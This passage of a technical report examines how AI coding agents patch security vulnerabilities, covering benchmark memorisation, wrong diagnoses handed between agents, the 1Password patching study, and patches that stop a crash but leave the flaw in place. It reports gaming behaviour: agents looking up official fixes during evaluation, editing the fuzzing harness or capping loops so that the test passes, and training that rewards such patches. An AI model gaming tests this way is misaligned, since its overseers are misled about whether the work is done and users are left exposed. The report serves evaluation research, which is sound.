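Shen and colleagues looked for such copying on *SEC-bench*, a benchmark of 300 public C and C++ vulnerabilities. They scored how closely each generated patch matched the developer's, giving 60% of the weight to the changed lines and 40% to the structure and data flow of the surrounding code. They counted a patch as probably memorised if it scored above 0.75 out of 1. In a separate sample of 100 labelled patches, every patch above this threshold really was similar to the developer's, and only 1.1% of those below it were.

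| Model | Close matches, model alone | Close matches, model in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the developer's fix, compared with 11% for the models alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent finds more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. But a model can also match the fix without recalling it. If a function lacks a null check, most competent programmers will add nearly the same line in the same place, and an agent that can test its work should find that line more often.

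Some of the agents may instead have looked up the official fix in the project's git history, unless Shen and colleagues removed it. Le and colleagues report that *SEC-bench* leaves the full history in the task. A model working alone could not have looked up the fix. The 25% is therefore a better estimate of how many patches closely match a published fix than of how many came from memory.

Copying probably had little effect on the PatchBench results, where at most 1.4% of the patches from the three agents tested were close matches. The AIxCC flaws were newer than the training data of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Copying is more likely with the Northwestern bugs, because their fixes had long been public. Le and colleagues point out that memorization can't explain why so many patches failed the maintainers' tests, since a copied fix would normally pass. They are right, but for the same reason the failure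 rate could be higher on new bugs, where there is no fix to copy.

An agent can also find an existing fix while it works. In one of Le and colleagues' case studies, Claude Code had web access and fetched the official fix within its first four tool calls. In another, an agent searched the git history for an earlier version of the bug and found a commit with the same change the new fix needed. A human programmer might reasonably do the same, but a newly discovered flaw has no official fix to look up.

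The researchers removed the git history in their standard setup and kept the official fixes where the agent couldn't read them. But six of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed keep the full git history, and none blocks network access completely. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* advises buyers of patching tools to ask whether the agent could access the internet or the git history during its evaluation.

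### Why the true error rate could be lower

A maintainer's test can reject a correct patch. Suppose the official fix for the message program returns the error code `TOO_LONG`, and the new test checks for it. A patch that rejects the same messages with `INVALID` removes the flaw and accepts all legitimate input, but it fails the test. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers' tests can require a particular repair strategy as well as the removal of the flaw. The rest of the program sometimes depends on that strategy, but it can also be just one of several good options.

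Le and colleagues therefore treat the share of patches that pass these tests as a lower bound on patch quality. Some of the 33 failed patches from Opus 4.7 may be acceptable. But a narrow test can also let a bad patch through, so some of the 68 that passed may be incorrect.

Faults in the evaluation software can also make a good patch fail. While fixing a bug in the web framework Fiber, an agent made a correct change and improved an existing test. The maintainers' new test changed the same lines, so the evaluation software couldn't add it and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of the cases in one full run. The researchers' standard setup avoids the problem by restoring the affected test files before adding the maintainers' tests.

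Timeouts can stop an agent from finishing, which lowers the number of flaws it repairs but doesn't necessarily increase the share of wrong patches among those it completes. In some runs, Claude Code made a hidden call to a second model before every shell command. The researchers' server didn't recognise that model, so each command waited about two minutes.

PatchBench's results should be read with caution, mainly because its tasks are deliberately hard. In every task, the developer's fix is outside the crash stack, which is true of only 92 of the 300 *SEC-bench* vulnerabilities (31%). Codex's 39% failure rate is therefore probably higher than it would be on an ordinary mix of flaws. If that rate applied to the 31%, and every crash-stopping patch for the other flaws were correct, the overall failure rate would be about 12%. The true rate for such a mix is probably higher, because agents also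 make mistakes when the fix is on the crash stack.

The other two studies may have selected easier cases. Many of the AIxCC flaws that the agents repaired needed only a standard fix, such as a bounds check or a safer parser setting. The Northwestern dataset includes only bugs whose official fix came with a test, in projects that could be built and tested in under half an hour. These requirements exclude many real repairs. *cve bench*, a set of recent Python vulnerabilities, was also meant to use maintainers' tests, but many security fixes had none. Projects that don't test their security fixes probably have weaker test suites overall, so more wrong patches would pass them.

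## When the patch writer is given a wrong diagnosis

When one agent diagnoses a flaw and another writes the patch, the writer usually receives a conclusion and a few snippets of code, but not the explanations that the first agent considered and rejected. The handover can also easily leave out the first agent's uncertainty, in which case the writer treats a tentative diagnosis as fact.

In the message program from the first section, the reported crash came from a long login message. A diagnosing agent that reads the stack trace might conclude that the login handler forgot to check the length. This is half right, since the handler doesn't check it, but the check belongs in the parsing routine. The rest of the system could then go through these steps:

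1. The writer adds a check to the login handler.
2. The critic, which has the same diagnosis, confirms that the patch adds the missing check to the right function.
3. The system replays the long login message, and the program no longer crashes.

The diagnosis is still untested, even though everything now seems to support it. The replay runs the real program, but it isn't independent evidence, because the diagnosing agent started from the same input. Most patches based on its diagnosis will stop that input whether or not the diagnosis is right.

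A successful replay is only weak evidence that the diagnosis was right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of diagnoses are right, that a patch based on a right diagnosis always stops the crash, and that a patch based on a wrong one stops it 80% of the time. A successful replay then raises the chance that the diagnosis was right from 70% to only about 74%. Sending a long status update would be a much more informative test, because the program would still crash.

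A failed replay doesn't necessarily reveal that the diagnosis is wrong either. If the system returns the error to the patch writer and leaves the diagnosis in the prompt, the writer may just implement the same wrong fix in a different way.

### 1Password's experiment

The best evidence on how a patch writer responds to a wrong diagnosis comes from *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet that the password-manager company 1Password published on 6 August 2026. They tested a single patching agent rather than a team, and put correct or incorrect information into its prompt. This is roughly what a diagnosing agent does when it hands over its conclusions.

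Researchers tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on six vulnerabilities in open-source software. The severity scores use CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10.

| Software | What an attacker could do | Disclosed in 2026 | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring AI, a Java framework | Run code remotely without logging in | 26 March | 9.8 |
| Apache ActiveMQ, a message broker | Run code remotely after logging in | 7 April | 8.8 |
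| Gemini CLI, a coding agent | Run code by getting around a trust check | 23 April | 10.0 |
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain higher privileges as a local user | 29 April | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome | Escape the browser's sandbox if the user interacts | 12 May | 8.3 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code remotely without logging in | 12 May | 9.8 |

Hoodlet explained the choice of flaws in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*. The team wanted flaws serious enough that a defender would be tempted to use a model, and less than two months old, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The team also required that the official fixes change several files, functions or code paths, which makes these flaws harder to fix than most.

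Each model attempted each vulnerability 540 times, with 20 attempts for each combination of nine prompts and three modes. In one mode the model wrote a patch in a single step, in another it could revise the patch with help from a validator, and in the third it could explore freely. The prompts imitated different ways developers write and varied in how complete and correct their information was.

This produced 6,480 attempts. An automated check searched the transcripts for signs that a model had looked up the official fix, and the team excluded 400 attempts as a result. Both models graded each of the remaining 6,080 patches, and the model that had written the patch did so in a fresh session. The published rates weight the two grades equally, so a patch that only one model graded as clean counts as half a clean patch.

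### What the percentages measure

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the first two rates in the table below, and TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* gives the other three. All five are shares of the 6,080 graded patches and add up to 99.9% because of rounding.

| Outcome | Share of graded patches |
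|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour (clean) | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one exploit path open | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

Of the models' patches, 48.4% closed the original vulnerability and 51.5% left it open. About 4.5% added a new vulnerability. Some patches also changed the program's behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input, subtly altering how the program parsed expressions, or replacing a list of permitted values with a list of forbidden ones.

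Even some of the successful patches were fragile. In more than a third of the patches in the first two rows, the model blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. For example, the Spring AI flaw let user input reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input instead of replacing the component with a restricted version, which would have been a correct fix. A differently written input might still get past the escaping.

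The 26.0% isn't comparable to the failure rates in the previous section. Those apply only to patches that had already stopped a crash, while 1Password's rate covers every graded attempt, including those that didn't stop the known exploit. The 26.0% is also an average over six vulnerabilities, and the clean rate varied considerably between them, so a different six could have given a very different average. Testing more patches for the same six would reveal almost nothing about how the models would do on other programs.

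### The effect of wrong guidance

The comparison between prompts is the most useful result for handovers. It is also the easiest to misread, because accounts of the study use two different measures: the share of patches that fixed the vulnerability and the share that fixed it cleanly.

flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post that cites the paper section by section, gives a fix rate of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* has the same 15.2%, against 50.4% with no guidance. For clean fixes, 1Password reports 31% with carefully checked guidance. A Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, gives 24.7% when the prompt suggested no fix and 7.4% when it suggested a plausible but wrong one.

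| Guidance in the prompt | Fixed the vulnerability | Fixed it cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

These figures come from separate accounts, so the two columns may not cover exactly the same prompts. They fit together well, though, since the clean rate is just under half the fix rate in every row. The 65% is clearly not a rate of clean fixes, although it is easily mistaken for one.

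1Password's own summary reports that 31% of patches were clean with correct information and "just 15%" with incorrect information. The 15% is probably the fix rate of 15.2%, in which case the summary compares a clean-patch rate with a fix rate and understates the effect. It could also be an average over several kinds of wrong information. In both columns of the table, wrong guidance cut the success rate to about a quarter of the rate with correct guidance.

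Wrong guidance was also much worse than none. Correct guidance raised the fix rate by about 15 percentage points, and wrong guidance lowered it by about 35. One can use these figures to estimate how reliable a diagnosing agent has to be before its diagnosis is worth passing on. If *p* is the chance that the diagnosis is right, then handing it over does as well as handing over nothing when:

65.0*p* + 15.2(1 − *p*) = 50.4

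The solution is *p* ≈ 0.71, and the clean rates give about 0.73. On these vulnerabilities, the writer would do better on its own than with a diagnosing agent that is right less than about 70% of the time. The real threshold may well be higher, because people who knew the official fix had checked the correct guidance in the study, while an agent's diagnosis can point to the right place and still be vague or incomplete.

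This estimate is tentative because it rests on six hard vulnerabilities, and the study's wrong guidance may have been more or less misleading than the mistakes an agent would make. The study also doesn't show how often diagnosing agents are wrong. The estimate may help explain why adding specialist agents gave mixed results in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but they didn't test this.

According to HeadTopics, the models sometimes found information through their own tool calls that contradicted their instructions, but followed the instructions anyway. They also tended to close only the route that the supplied test demonstrated and to miss a neighbouring route with the same flaw. A model that behaves like this will not reliably correct another agent's mistake, even when it has the tools to do so.

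The AI Now Institute's demonstration with agents that review untrusted code suggests that hostile text in a bug report or in the code can also mislead a patching agent.

### Who graded the patches

The two models under test also did the study's grading, and they made many mistakes. flyingpenguin notes that, according to the paper, the automated grade matched the team's human review only 65.9% of the time. Some of these disagreements may have been over whether a patch had changed the program's behaviour, which matters less than whether it closed the vulnerability. Still, grades this unreliable are a poor basis for a figure as exact as 26.0%.

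The graders also missed some new vulnerabilities. For Copy Fail, they treated the maintainers' first fix as the right answer, but that fix contained an off-by-one error, which the maintainers later corrected. In a comparison that didn't use the graders, Mierczuk and colleagues found the same error in 248 of 783 patches, only 24 of which the graders had caught. If the other 224 had counted, the share of patches with a new vulnerability would have risen from 4.5% to roughly 8%. In Chrome, about 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the vulnerability into another function instead of removing it, and the graders called many of these clean.

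Such grading errors affect the comparison between prompts less than they affect the overall rate. A grader that makes the same mistakes regardless of the prompt will usually shrink a difference between two groups rather than create one. flyingpenguin accepts this part of the study, even though it accuses 1Password of disinformation, and argues that a fifty-point gap is too large for the grading errors to explain.

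The grading could have exaggerated the gap. The graders compared each patch with the official fix, and a patch that followed wrong guidance would look less like that fix. They may therefore have rejected a few valid but unusual repairs, but this seems unlikely to explain most of a fifty-point difference.

### Trail of Bits' critique

Trail of Bits published a more technical critique, *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*, on 15 September 2026. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, Trail of Bits found that some prompts told the agents to apply the wrong fix and others prohibited testing. The study had also used the default reasoning settings instead of the highest available. After excluding cases where a model seemed to have used the official fix, Trail of Bits calculated that 2,634 of 3,067 patches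 (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Trail of Bits describes in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) how it is working with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source projects, and 1Password's paper uses two patches from that effort as a case study. The paper was the first project of 1Password's new research group. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that all the paper's authors had come to 1Password from Trail of Bits, where Hussain had also worked. Readers can check much of the argument because 1Password released all 6,480 patches.

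The objection to the prompts is right about the average. 1Password chose how many of its nine prompts would mislead the models, and a different number would have changed the overall rate. No one knows how often real patching agents get misleading instructions, so the 26.0% can't serve as a general success rate.

But the misleading prompts explain only a small part of the low figure. Even with only correct guidance, the clean rate was 31%. The difficulty of the vulnerabilities probably matters more. Earlier in 2026, Team Atlanta's best combinations of agent and model correctly repaired about 71% of the AIxCC flaws, many of which needed only a standard fix.

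More reasoning and testing might also have helped, as Trail of Bits suggests. It is unclear how much, because a model can use the extra reasoning to carry out a wrong instruction more thoroughly. Higher reasoning settings also cost more. Testing would help most if it went beyond the supplied exploit, because even a patch based on a wrong diagnosis can often block that exploit.

Wheeler notes that Trail of Bits itself calls the 86% far too generous as a measure of repair. The 3,067 patches are about half of those in the study and may not be typical. If they are typical, comparing the 86% with the 48.4% that closed the vulnerability suggests that more than two in five of the patches that blocked the exploit left another way in. This is a rough guess because the graders are unreliable, but the two headline figures are at least compatible, since one counts patches that passed a single test and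 the other counts patches that two models judged complete and harmless.

A prompt that orders the wrong fix is an unfair test of whether a model can find the right one, which is why the average was misleading. The comparison between prompts is still relevant to handovers, because in a system with separate agents for planning and writing, the writer gets orders of this kind whenever the planner is wrong. The main uncertainty is how firmly the planner states its conclusion. A writer that reads "the cause may be in the login handler, but check the callers" has more reason to look elsewhere than one that reads "add a length check to the login handler".

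Hussain's objections are mostly about the quality of the research. The paper claimed there was very little earlier work, although Meta's AutoPatchBench had appeared more than a year before, and its "peer review" consisted of three people from the industry reading it. These are good reasons for someone else to repeat the study, but they don't identify an error in the comparison between prompts.

### 1Password's reply

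1Password revised its account of the study in October 2026 and answered the criticism without naming the critics. It said the first phase had modelled constraints a developer might plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits, and wrong information about the cause or the fix. It acknowledged feedback that these constraints may have limited what the patching agents could produce, and said a useful next question was whether stronger verification would change the results.

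The revised page keeps the 26.0% figure but now says repeatedly that this average includes prompts of mixed accuracy and that the rate varied between vulnerabilities. That reasonably answers the complaint about the prompts, since people do give agents wrong information. It answers the complaint about the grading less well, because the page invites readers to inspect the patches but doesn't mention that the graders agreed with human reviewers only about two-thirds of the time.

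On the same page, Anthropic, whose model was one of the two in the study, recommends verifying patches by running them instead of only inspecting them, and keeping domain experts as the final reviewers for now.

A diagnosis can also be tested by running the program before anyone writes a patch. For example, a long status update should cause a crash if the parsing routine is at fault, but should be harmless if only the login handler is. The system could ask the diagnosing agent for a prediction like this and send the message to the unpatched program. This would take seconds and could keep the patch writer from starting with the wrong function, but it works only if the agent thinks of an input for which the competing explanations imply different results.

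### A right diagnosis followed by a wrong patch

Correcting the diagnosis doesn't always produce a correct patch. In the nginx double free described earlier, Team Atlanta's agents found the right cause but only cleared the pointer. The team's *Vincent, One Puzzle for Our Ensemble Toward High-quality Patches* reports that the patched program still had a heap overflow that the Prefer header could trigger.

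The missing information was an nginx convention. When a function finds an invalid header, it must end the request with an error status and return an error code to its caller. The sanitizer report shows where the memory was freed twice but doesn't include this convention, so an agent can read the report correctly and still write a bad patch.

To remedy this, Team Atlanta had its agent Vincent infer properties of the program before writing a patch. The model can search the code again during this step. For the nginx flaw, the resulting patch cleared the pointer and also rejected the request, as the project requires.

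This patch is better evidence for the extra step than the list of properties alone, but it is one success on the flaw that prompted the team to add the step. The listed properties don't clearly rule out the incomplete patch, so the second search may have helped only because it led the model to read how other functions handle bad headers. To find out, the team would have to run the same model on many flaws with and without the step.

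The step offers less protection when the diagnosis is wrong. Vincent uses the root-cause report to decide which properties are relevant, so an error there can lead it to look for rules in the wrong part of the program. If the resulting patch doesn't compile, still crashes or fails a test, Vincent gives the logs to the model and asks for another patch, with the original diagnosis still in its context. Team Atlanta's description includes no step for discarding the diagnosis after repeated failures. Atlantis as a whole had some protection because its other agents diagnosed the flaw independently, but they were used only if Vincent's patch hadn't already passed.

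## Patches that stop the crash and leave the flaw

An agent can stop a crash without finding its root cause, usually by adding a check where the program stopped. Shen and colleagues trace one such patch in mruby, a compact implementation of the Ruby language. The flaw, CVE-2022-1276, let a Ruby program read memory outside a buffer.

### A miscount in mruby

mruby first compiles a program to bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and then runs the bytecode on a virtual machine. The compiler and the virtual machine have to agree on how a method call passes its arguments. For up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own register, a numbered storage slot. For 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to work out which layout to expect.

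The compiler got this wrong for some assignments to part of a string or array, such as `text[0, 5] = "Hello"`, which Ruby treats as method calls. If the call also has keyword arguments (arguments passed by name), they together take up one slot and the assigned value takes up another, so the compiler has to start packing at 13 positional arguments (13 + 2 = 15). It sets this limit correctly, but a later check in the same function uses 14, the limit for calls without keyword arguments.

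A call with 12 positional arguments works because the total is 14, and both the compiler and the virtual machine use separate registers. With 13, the total is 15, and the compiler still uses separate registers, but the virtual machine treats the first one as a pointer to an array. If that register holds a number, the virtual machine uses the number as an address and reads whatever memory is there.

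The sanitizer stops the program in the virtual machine's argument-reading code. The compiler has finished by then, so it doesn't appear in the stack trace. The developer corrected the compiler's check, while the agent added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurs, that the value is an array. The table shows what happens to calls with keyword arguments and 13 positional ones.

| Call | Original program | Agent's patch | Developer's patch |
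|---|---|---|---|
| Assign to part of a string; first argument is a number | Reads outside the buffer | No crash | Passes the right arguments |
| Assign to part of a string; first argument is an array | Silently uses the wrong arguments | Silently uses the wrong arguments | Passes the right arguments |
| Assign to part of an array; first argument is a number | Reads outside the buffer | Reads outside the buffer | Passes the right arguments |

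Suppose the first argument in the second row is the array `[0, 5, "Hello"]`. It passes the agent's check, and the method runs as if the caller had supplied only those three values. Every read stays inside valid memory, so the sanitizer reports nothing.

The third row shows the more obvious security problem. The virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent's patch protects only one of them. An attacker can switch from a string to an array and still read outside the buffer.

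### Other ways to leave a flaw behind

The agent's check in mruby guards the crash site, and such a guard can fail even when it looks more like a repair. In the chemistry library rdkit, malformed values caused a buffer overflow. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol enlarged the buffer just before the line that overflowed. This stopped the overflow in that buffer, but with other inputs the same malformed values reached different arrays further on.

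Some patches cover only one of several places that need the fix. In Mongoose, the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested missed the combined source file because of the misleading sanitizer report, so any program built from that file would still have the flaw. In systemd and the photo-metadata library libexif, a memory-handling function left a dangling pointer, which refers to memory the program has already released. Agents cleared the pointer in the code that called the function but did not change the function itself, so other callers could have the same problem.

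The models of the time could repair flaws like these. Systems in the AIxCC final correctly repaired both dangling pointers and two of the three Mongoose flaws.

Models also sometimes protect a route that the maintainers missed. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes patches for an access-control flaw, disclosed in 2023, in the data platform InLong. In some patches, the models also protected a second function, `forceDelete`, which was vulnerable for the same reason, though nobody had asked them to look there. The maintainers did not release a fix for that function until June 2026.

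For several timeouts caused by infinite loops in PDFBox, the agents set a fixed limit on the number of iterations instead of repairing the loop. The program then stops in time to pass the replay, but the condition that should have ended the loop is still wrong. The limit may cut off a long but valid document if it is too low, or still let an attacker waste a lot of computing time if it is too high. For example, if each faulty object in a file takes one second to reach the limit, a file with 1,000 of them keeps the program running for almost 17 minutes.

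PDFBox also had a flaw in how it parsed XML. An XML document can refer to outside files or web addresses, and a parser that follows these references may let an attacker read private files or send requests from the server. Java's XML parsers have several separate settings that restrict this. In one case, an agent changed some of them but omitted a critical one. The mistake is hard to see by reading the patch, because each line it adds is correct.

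Some patches don't change the vulnerable code. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) describes one such patch for a buffer overflow in a video decoder. The repair agent PatchAgent attributed the crash to the fuzzing harness and changed the harness's buffer-size calculation. The crash stopped, but the decoder was unchanged, and programs that use it don't include the harness. A rule against editing the harness would have automatically blocked this patch, but not the others in this section.

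### How often agents patch the crash site

Shen and colleagues examined where Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol edited code to patch the 300 flaws in *SEC-bench*. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks, which require only that the original input no longer causes a crash. It edited a function on the crash stack in 81% of its patches. For the 92 flaws that the developers had fixed outside the crash stack, Codex still edited a function on the stack 64% of the time.

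The developers fixed the other 208 flaws in functions on the stack, so editing one isn't a mistake in itself. The two percentages imply that Codex edited a function on the stack in about 88% of those cases. It was somewhat more likely to edit other code when the developers' fix was off the stack, but even then it changed a function from the crash report most of the time. The 64% shows how strongly the crash report influences where an agent makes its changes. It is not an error rate, because some of those patches may be valid alternatives to the developers' fix.

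PatchBench gives a better idea of how often such patches are wrong, because the fix for every task is outside the crash stack. Shen and colleagues inspected the patches that stopped the original crash but failed a stricter check. For each of the three agents they counted, about half of these patches were incomplete local checks, such as a bounds check, null check or early return near the crash. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

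| Agent and model | Crash-stopping patches that failed | Failures due to an incomplete local check | Share of all crash-stopping patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 81 | 41 (51%) | 20% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 87 | 47 (54%) | 23% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 39 (54%) | 23% |

The similar rates suggest that the problem isn't specific to one company's model. They would probably be lower on an ordinary mix of flaws.

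Replaying more triggering inputs would catch many of these patches, but not all. Only 33 of Codex's patches failed on another known triggering input, so at least eight of its 41 incomplete checks stopped every known triggering input. The researchers caught these only by also testing how the program handled harmless inputs.

### Why agents stop at the crash

A guard at the crash site is usually the easiest patch to write. The sanitizer report gives the file, the line and the kind of error, and an agent can often add a check there without understanding how the bad value arose. To fix the mruby flaw properly, the agent has to work backwards from the virtual machine to the compiler, which had finished running before the crash.

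The agent also gains little from the extra work of a proper repair. PatchBench instructed agents to fix the root cause, but a guard and a proper repair both passed the only test the agents had, so an agent that stops when the test passes can stop at a guard. The results suggest that asking for a root-cause fix isn't enough if the agent can't check whether it has made one.

Training may make models more likely to write patches that stop the crash and leave the flaw. Le and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on agents' successful attempts, and that each bad patch counted as a success trains a model to write more like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard stops the reported crash 95% of the time and an attempted root-cause repair does so 70% of the time. Training will favour the guard if the reward depends only on that crash. The root-cause repair may become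 the better strategy if the reward also depends on other triggering inputs and the guard stops all of them only 40% of the time. This risk is plausible, but Le and colleagues didn't measure the effect in a trained model.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that agents given a lot of unfiltered context tend to give up on the root cause and suppress the crash. The paper's prototype, Kumushi, uses evidence from running the program to rank the functions most likely to be at fault before a model writes the patch. In tests on 178 C and C++ flaws, it beat PatchAgent by 18% on plausible patches. Experts also preferred its patches to those from Codex by a 20% margin, a difference the automatic checks had missed.

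Another approach is to make the test harder each time a patch passes it. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, describe a system with one agent that attacks and another that patches:

1. The attacking agent writes an exploit that works on the original program.
2. The patching agent changes the program until the exploit fails.
3. The attacking agent looks for a different exploit of the same flaw in the patched program.
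4. If it finds one, the new exploit becomes a permanent test, and the patching agent tries again.

Ordinary software, rather than either agent, runs the exploit and determines whether it worked. It treats a timeout or a failed build as inconclusive, so that a broken test doesn't count as a successful patch.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tried this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of the runs, the attacking agent found another working exploit after the patch had blocked the first. Those first patches would have passed a replay of the original exploit while leaving the code open to attack. The true figure could be higher, since the attacking agent had a limited budget and may have missed some exploits. The 41% is not the failure rate of the finished patches, because the patching agent then had a chance to respond.

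The researchers tested the final patches against exploits that neither agent had seen. Of the exploits that the official fix blocks, patches from a single attempt by Claude Code blocked 78.1%, and extra rounds with the attacking agent raised that to 84.7%. Of the exploits that get past the official fix, the share blocked rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. Even after the extra rounds, about 15% of the exploits that the official fix blocks still worked.

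### Why such a patch can be worse than none

Le and colleagues call a patch that stops the triggering input but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the vulnerability. This is too strong as a general rule for incomplete patches, since blocking one exploit that attackers are already using can protect users while the maintainers work on a proper repair. Most of the harm comes from what people do after the crash has stopped.

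The main danger is that someone closes the bug report. Developers then have no reason to keep looking for the root cause, and users who install the update believe they are safe. A project that automatically closes reports when the saved input stops crashing the program would make this mistake without anyone reading the patch.

An old fix in plexus-utils, a Java library used by the build tool Maven, shows how long a flaw can go unnoticed after its report is closed. The library extracts archives into a folder, but an archived file with a name such as `../escape.txt` could be written outside that folder. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that each extracted file's path starts with the folder's path, but it compared the paths as plain text. If the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` also passed, because its path starts with the same characters.

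The maintainers had found the right function and understood the attack, and their check blocked the reported file, but they took more than nine years to add the missing separator after the folder's name. In official fixes, Iranmanesh and colleagues found 14 such gaps that the projects later closed. People wrote those fixes, but a system that writes many patches and closes the reports itself could create such gaps much faster.

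An incomplete patch can also make the remaining flaw harder for a fuzzer to find. The saved input no longer causes a crash, so replaying it seems to confirm the fix. In mruby, a fuzzer could still find the flaw through an assignment to an array and open a new report. It would have much more trouble finding the calls that silently use the wrong arguments, because they don't crash. A guard that discards a bad value and lets the program continue may also hide the error until it causes damage somewhere else.

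Finally, the patch may help attackers, as the login-handler patch would in the message program. An attacker who reads the agent's new check in mruby might infer that arguments sometimes arrive in the wrong layout, and try the other methods that read them. A complete fix also reveals where the flaw was, but it protects everyone who installs it, while an incomplete fix leaves them exposed. It is hard to estimate how often attackers find flaws this way, but the risk is greatest when the report was private and the patch is the first public sign of the flaw.

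### Guards as a temporary measure

Despite these dangers, a guard can be worth using while developers prepare a proper fix. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a vulnerability in 2021, according to figures from Google's Project Zero that Shen and colleagues cite. In 2024, the Linux kernel had about 1,500 unfixed bugs that a single fuzzing service had found. For some of these flaws, a small change that makes an attack less harmful could help long before anyone understands the root cause.

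Zheng and colleagues designed CodeMechanic to write such guards and to call them temporary. It handles only reads and writes outside a buffer. A model first identifies the pointer that the program was using at the crash and the start and end of the buffer, with help from a code search and a debugger. The system compares the results with the sanitizer's record of the memory. It then inserts a check just before the dangerous access, roughly like this:

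```c
if (ptr < start || ptr + sizeof(*ptr) > end)
    exit(0);
```

If the pointer is out of bounds, the program stops before corrupting memory. An attacker who might otherwise have run their own code can then only shut the program down. That is a good trade for a tool that converts one image at a time, but it may not be for a server that many people depend on, because anyone who can send the triggering input can take the service offline.

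Zheng and colleagues compared CodeMechanic with PatchAgent and another repair agent, San2Patch, on 101 flaws. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and had up to five attempts per flaw. The researchers then examined every patch that stopped the crash.

| System | Patches that stopped the crash | Judged acceptable | Equivalent to the developer's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 (67%) | 17 |
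| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 (64%) | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 (38%) | 4 |

A guard at the crash site can be a proper repair, since 17 of these patches were equivalent to the developer's fix. But CodeMechanic, which is restricted to guards, had only a slightly higher share of acceptable patches than PatchAgent. Its real advantage is larger, because the researchers also accepted patches that silently mishandled malformed input. Four of PatchAgent's patches and six of San2Patch's did this, whereas CodeMechanic's guards stop the program.

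A third of CodeMechanic's guards were still unacceptable. In one, the model set the end of the buffer to the position the program was about to read, so the guard would stop the program on valid input. In another, it copied a memory address from the debugger into the code. Addresses can change between runs, so that guard might not work the next time, leaving the flaw open to attack. Someone would probably notice the first mistake quickly, because the program would stop working. The second could go unnoticed for as long as an incomplete permanent fix, so someone should read a temporary guard before relying on it.

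Even a correct guard protects only the access that follows it, so in mruby a guard in the string method would not protect arrays. This is acceptable in a temporary fix if the maintainers know about it. A comment in the code should mark the guard as temporary and cite the bug report, which should stay open until someone fixes the root cause. The guard should also record each time it stops the program. The `exit(0)` in CodeMechanic's example isn't ideal for this because an exit code of zero normally means that the program finished successfully, so monitoring software may ignore it.

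Maintainers can also keep a second build without the guard and replay the original input on it. As long as that build crashes, the flaw is still there, even if the guarded build runs normally. Fuzzing the unguarded build can reveal other inputs that trigger the flaw, while fuzzing the guarded one may get past the crash and test code that the fuzzer couldn't reach before.

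## Patches that break or change the program

A patch can remove a flaw completely and still do damage by changing how the program handles ordinary input. Two of the patches to the message program did this, one by deleting the copy and the other by setting the limit too low. Similar mistakes occur in real software, as do others that are harder to notice because the program keeps running but gives slightly wrong results.

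### Deleting a feature to remove the flaw

nDPI is a library that works out which applications are producing the traffic on a network. It can't read connections encrypted with TLS, so it relies on details that remain visible, such as the name of the server. One PatchBench task contains a buffer overflow in the code that copies these details. According to Shen and colleagues, Buttercup avoided the overflow by deleting the whole block that extracts them.

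The agents' only test was the input that had triggered the crash, and it passed because the unsafe copies no longer ran. The patched library can still examine other traffic, but programs that use it no longer get the TLS details.

A rule against deleting code would prevent such patches, but it would also block some correct ones. The right fix for a double free may be to remove the second call that frees the memory. The flaws planted in the AIxCC final included backdoors in curl, systemd and the Java library Commons Compress, and Zhang and colleagues note that these could be fixed just by deleting them.

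A better safeguard is to test whether the feature still works. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 tasks in which agents audit and repair a repository, accepts a patch only if it blocks the exploits and preserves the original functionality. For example, an agent can't repair a file server by disabling downloads, because the server's purpose is to provide them. This safeguard requires someone to write the functional test before the agent starts.

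### Rejecting valid input

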